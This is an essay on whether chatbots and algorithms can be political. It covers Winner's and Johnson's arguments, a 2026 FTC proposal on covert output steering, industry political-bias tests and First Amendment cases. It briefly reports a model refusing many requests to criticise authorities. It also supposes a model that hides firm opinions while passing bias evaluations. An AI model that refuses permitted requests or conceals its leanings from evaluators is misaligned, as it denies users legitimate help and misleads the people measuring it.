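The claim that political criticism can't apply to mathematics is older than ChatGPT. In January 2019, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told an audience in New York that facial-recognition algorithms carry racial bias because the people who make them build in their own assumptions. Ryan Saavedra, a reporter for the conservative Daily Wire, mocked her on Twitter for claiming that algorithms, "which are driven by math", are racist.

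Evidence already supported her claim. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Saavedra was right that a program can't despise anyone. But a program that runs on mathematics can still be racist if the word also describes something that serves people worse because of their race.

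### Bridges and tomatoes

Saavedra's remark relies on the idea that technology is value-neutral. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this idea in a 2014 essay on the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Pitt thinks values belong to people, who express them in deciding what to build and how to use it, and that nobody could point to the value in a blueprint. On this view, "political" describes commitments, which only people have.

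Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them, so an object can be political by helping to settle who has power over whom. His best-known example is the overpasses on Long Island's parkways, which the official Robert Moses supposedly had built too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers couldn't easily reach the beach. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because buses weren't allowed on the parkways anyway.

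Winner's tomato harvester example is closer to the case of language models, because he didn't think anyone had plotted the outcome. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that made economic sense only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The harvester still had political effects, but the overpasses, if the story is true, were also designed to have them.

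Pitt could accept all these facts and still say that the politics lay with the university and the growers, so he and Winner disagree mostly about what to call political. A practical advantage of Winner's usage is that we can examine a machine's effects on people without first establishing what its makers wanted.

### Values in the choice of errors

Gabbrielle Johnson starts from the 2019 dispute in "Are Algorithms Value-Free?" and argues that values enter machine learning through more than the data. Her main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers have to choose what data to use and what to predict. Nobody has a record of every crime, so they may train the software to predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. They must also decide which errors matter most, since the software will wrongly classify some people as dangerous and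 others as safe.

The developer of a filter for political leaflets has to choose which errors to accept. Suppose the filter receives 1,000 leaflets, 50 of which incite violence. To choose between a strict and a lenient setting, the developer has to decide how many blocked harmless leaflets would be as bad as one missed leaflet that incites violence.

| Setting | Incitements missed | Harmless leaflets blocked | Total cost if a missed incitement counts as 10 blocked leaflets | Total cost if it counts as 20 |
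|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 190 | 210 | 230 |
| Lenient | 15 | 19 | 169 | 319 |

The lenient setting is better if a missed incitement is less than about 13 times as bad as a blocked leaflet, and the strict one is better if it is more. The developer can't find the right ratio by collecting more leaflets, because it depends on how much one cares about public order relative to free speech.

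Richard Rudner made a version of this argument about science in 1953. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. That reply is less useful to a chatbot's maker, because the chatbot has to either write the leaflet or not.

"Political" here describes design choices. Johnson's argument shows that a model's makers can't avoid such choices, but it doesn't show that any given model leans left or right. If all models are political in this sense, calling one political isn't much of a criticism. A critic also needs to say which choice was wrong and who is worse off because of it.

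### A proposal to police steering

People often complain that a company has "steered" its model, which suggests that the model was heading somewhere else beforehand. A policy that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed on 1 July 2026 relies on the same idea. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* would apply section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, to companies that secretly direct their models towards ideological ends.

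*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems give the best output they can within technical limits. Customers believe this, and one developer found that they accept answers without checking them over 90 per cent of the time. They therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company says otherwise. A company that deliberately aims its system at something else without telling customers is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

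The motive could also be to obey a state law. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which it says pushes companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning outputs that disadvantage one group even if they never mention it. According to the FTC (2026) announcement, which addresses a question that a December 2025 executive order had assigned to the agency, federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law that the order attacked, and that the original never expressly required ideological bias.

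The FTC's proposal exempts ordinary errors. A model that invents a date because of technical limits doesn't deceive anyone in the FTC's sense, since no one decided to make its answer worse. The proposal also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content not protected by the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution.

Companies can avoid liability by disclosing what they are doing. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the disclosure must "clearly and conspicuously dispel" the idea that the system tries to give the best possible answer. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later disappears into fine print probably wouldn't be either. The more a company's aims differ from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice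 has to be.

The FTC's theory would seem to apply if a company trained its chatbot to refuse to write leaflets against country B's government, in order to protect its sales there, and advertised the chatbot as an assistant for any writing task. It would not obviously apply if the refusal came from several raters' unrelated preferences, because nobody would have steered the chatbot toward it. The theory would also not cover most of what American models may have learned from censored Chinese text. In CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says there is a real debate about disinformation that models have absorbed, but that the FTC's proposal doesn't address it.

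### Whether an unsteered model exists

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. The most common technical objection was that a model has no natural state for a developer to steer it away from. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that developers make subjective choices at every stage and that there is no "unaltered" baseline to return to.

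The most obvious candidate for a baseline is the pre-trained model, before it is trained on raters' judgements. But the three organisations note that "accuracy" for such a model strictly means matching the probabilities in its training text. A model can do this perfectly and lean either way, as in the example of the two protest collections. The pre-trained model is also a poor assistant. Turning it into a chatbot that could be called accurate requires some judgements about what a good answer looks like, such as those the InstructGPT team's contractors supplied.

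A second candidate is the truth. This works for a question about the capital of France, but many requests have no single best answer. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, ZwillGen, describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT named Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini named Henry Ford instead of Einstein. None of these lists is wrong, and no fact could show which of them a company had distorted.

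ZwillGen also doubts that errors are separate from design. A developer has to choose the confidence threshold at which a model gives an answer instead of "I don't know". A lower threshold gives users more answers, but also more made-up ones. So some of the errors that the FTC excuses as technical limits result from a deliberate trade-off between answers and accuracy, both of which users want.

The FTC is right that correcting bias can make a model less accurate, and the critics are less convincing when they suggest that it always improves accuracy. ZwillGen's example is facial recognition, where training on more varied faces improved results for the people whom earlier systems had failed. The example works because each photograph has a right answer. In lending or hiring, the groups may differ in the outcome that the developer is predicting, and forcing equal results can then make the predictions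 somewhat less accurate, though there may be excellent reasons to accept that loss.

Public opinion could provide a third baseline, by which a neutral model would be midway between the main parties. But a model at the midpoint in the United States would be well off-centre in Sweden, and the midpoint moves after elections. On a factual dispute, the midpoint position may also be false.

### The best defence of the proposal

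A company's promise to its customers can give the FTC a baseline, so the FTC doesn't need a natural state. Suppose a guidebook promises to list a city's best restaurants but secretly lists those that pay for a mention. No neutral list of the best restaurants exists, so the publisher had to make choices anyway, but it still deceived readers by choosing on different grounds from the ones it advertised.

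Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts much of this. He says customers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect, and he supports the exemption for errors and the principle that good motives don't excuse deception. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) describes a similarly narrow reading, which concerns what companies promise about chatbots rather than every answer a chatbot gives. On this reading, a company that advertised neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot towards liberal views would be an easy case.

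This defence doesn't require the model to have any views, since one can consistently deny that a chatbot has desires and still accuse its maker of giving it a political slant. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson seems to think models have no views. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he says he will "resist this anthropomorphising of these tools" and suggests that the developers who instruct AI agents would be liable for harm.

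Even so, the proposal goes further than the guidebook case justifies. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" don't promise much, and Sayyed argues that much of this language is puffery under the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception, a term for boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously. The 90 per cent figure may show that people trust chatbots, but it doesn't show what they think developers trained the chatbots to do. The FTC concedes that systems usually pursue several objectives and that customers often expect this, so it would need evidence about which hidden objectives surprise people.

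The examples are also one-sided. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her purpose in the same formal sense as an answer that reflects a hidden concern for equity, yet the FTC exempts the first and condemns the second. Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes, according to CyberScoop, while Elon Musk's publicly admitted interventions in Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, don't appear. The America First Legal Foundation urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full because it thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models treat liberal values as neutral. A rule about broken promises should apply equally to a company that hides a conservative slant, and the FTC could easily have included such an example.

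The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by the end of September 2026. Mint still described it as a proposal that month. Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. The agency would use it to tell companies how it intends to use its existing powers, and a court could disagree.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance in December 2025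 told agencies to ask sellers for documents about their models and for a way to report outputs that break the principles.

The order sensibly gives a user's request a special status. A speechwriter who asks for a partisan speech should get one, and nobody would be deceived. But the order also lists some ideas as objectionable, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Citizens and social scientists disagree about whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains. A model that treated the idea as either dogma or delusion would be taking a side.

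Public Knowledge and its co-signatories accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose what speech it adopts. They object to extending the same preferences to products that everyone else buys.

### How companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and they defined it differently.

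OpenAI's test, from October, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic range from liberal to conservative in slant and from neutral to emotionally charged in tone. Another model grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own;
- covering only one side where several are legitimate;
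- declining to discuss politics without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly in replies to charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts had more effect than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed any sign of political bias. The total includes replies on non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. In July 2025, the company had told Axios that users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day, 0.01 per cent of which is 250,000.

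Anthropic's test, from November, compares replies to paired requests, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either reply was a refusal.

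| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic used its own model as the grader, which invites suspicion, but the company reported similar results with other graders, including GPT-5, and published the test so others could repeat it.

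Anthropic's method resembles the leaflet case, since it changes one feature of a request and checks whether the model treats the request differently. It doesn't need a natural baseline because it compares the two replies with each other. Somebody still has to decide which requests make a fair pair. Essays for and against a higher minimum wage seem to deserve equal effort, but an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism doesn't deserve as much as one claiming they don't, at least if the task is to inform people. A model can also treat both requests equally by writing two equally bad essays.

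OpenAI's list of faults is based on the view that a chatbot should not express political opinions as its own. That is defensible for a product with users of every party, but it is still a view about how such a product should behave in a democracy. Newspaper columnists express their own political opinions, and there is nothing wrong with that. Under OpenAI's test, the developer also decides which views are legitimate enough to need covering.

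Both tests focus on American politics in English, and a model that does well on them may do badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only about 3 per cent of the requests in Anthropic's test. In the Oversight Board's study, it refused a far larger share of requests to criticise authorities, especially in restrictive jurisdictions. These results are compatible because a model can treat Democrats and Republicans even-handedly without doing the same for the British and Thai kings.

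Neither test shows whether a model holds a political view. A model with firm opinions could pass by arguing well for positions it rejects, as a good barrister can. Better essays for one side in the training text could also cause a model to fail even if it has no opinions.

### Whose speech an output is

American courts face a version of this question when they decide whose speech, if anyone's, a chatbot's outputs are. If the outputs are its maker's speech, the First Amendment severely limits the government's power to correct their slant.

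The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, but the majority treated a platform's choices about what to display as expression and said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech it thinks is biased. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories argue that the same reasoning protects the choices made in training a model. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to carry a permanent notice admitting to an ideological aim.

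They also cite *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), in which New York residents who supported democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu for excluding their writings from its search results in the United States. The judge dismissed the case because the First Amendment protected Baidu's editorial choices. The law can thus treat a company's suppression of political content as the company's own speech. This precedent would be unfavourable to a user who wanted to sue over the leaflet.

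In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that an algorithm can carry out a platform's own decision about what to promote, but she saw that language models might be different. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" would have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners told an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and left a language model to decide which those were. The answer depends on how far a person's judgement extends into the result. A company that writes a rule against leaflets about country B has clearly made the choice. If the refusal came from thousands of ratings that nobody compared, it is hard to say what the company meant to express.

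In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

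The users' right to read a chatbot's outputs could matter more than the company's right, because it doesn't depend on who, if anyone, is speaking. People have a right to read an anonymous pamphlet, for example, without knowing whose opinions it contains. A deflationist could therefore support constitutional protection for chatbots' outputs.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, which concerned licensed professionals' conversations with clients, not AI. Sayyed reads it as confirming that rules targeting a viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional even in one-to-one settings. The ruling would help a company that challenged the FTC's policy, but only if courts accept that the model's outputs involve protected speech. Sayyed notes that *Moody* left that question open.

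A company that claims this protection argues that training is an editorial judgement and that the outputs express it. It can then hardly tell a user who complains of bias that the chatbot is only mathematics. It can still deny that the model has opinions, since a newspaper's layout has none either. But it has accepted that the outputs reflect somebody's choices, and it can be asked to defend those choices.

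Disclosure rules are easier to reconcile with free speech when they concern facts. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish their system instructions, which already exist and can be published without admitting to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Such a rule would reveal an operator's instruction not to write leaflets about country B. If the refusal came from the weights, the rule would reveal nothing, and outsiders would still need to run paired tests.

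### Which political words need someone with views

Political words differ in how much they presuppose, and the calculator argument is right about only some of them.

| Description of a chatbot | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "Its answers are slanted" | The outputs measurably favour one side relative to a stated standard |
| "It treats the two countries unequally" | Changing the country changes the result, although the cases are relevantly alike |
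| "It helps the government of country B" | The outputs benefit that government, whether or not anyone intended this |
| "Its design reflects political values" | People made choices that favoured some values over others |
| "It is a propaganda tool" | Someone uses it to promote a cause |
| "It sympathises with country B's government" | The model, or the assistant persona, has an attitude |
| "It is a hypocrite" | It has a standard of its own that it professes and fails to keep |

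Only the last two descriptions require the chatbot itself to have views. The others require an output, an effect, a design choice or a person with a purpose, so a deflationist can accept all of them. "Racist" and "biased" can belong to either group, which is why Saavedra and Ocasio-Cortez could argue without addressing the same claim.

"Partisan" is also ambiguous. Calling a leaflet or a chatbot partisan may mean only that its text favours a party. But we also call people partisans for their loyalty, which shows when a party changes its policy. If a party that has always supported free trade comes out for tariffs, its loyal members will tend to follow, while members who cared mainly about free trade will object. Researchers could tell a chatbot about an invented reversal like this and ask it to write about tariffs for an ordinary reader. If its support moved with the party across many such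 reversals, without anyone asking it to take the party's side, "partisan" would begin to fit in the stronger sense. If it went on praising free trade, it would have at most a slant towards a policy the party used to support.
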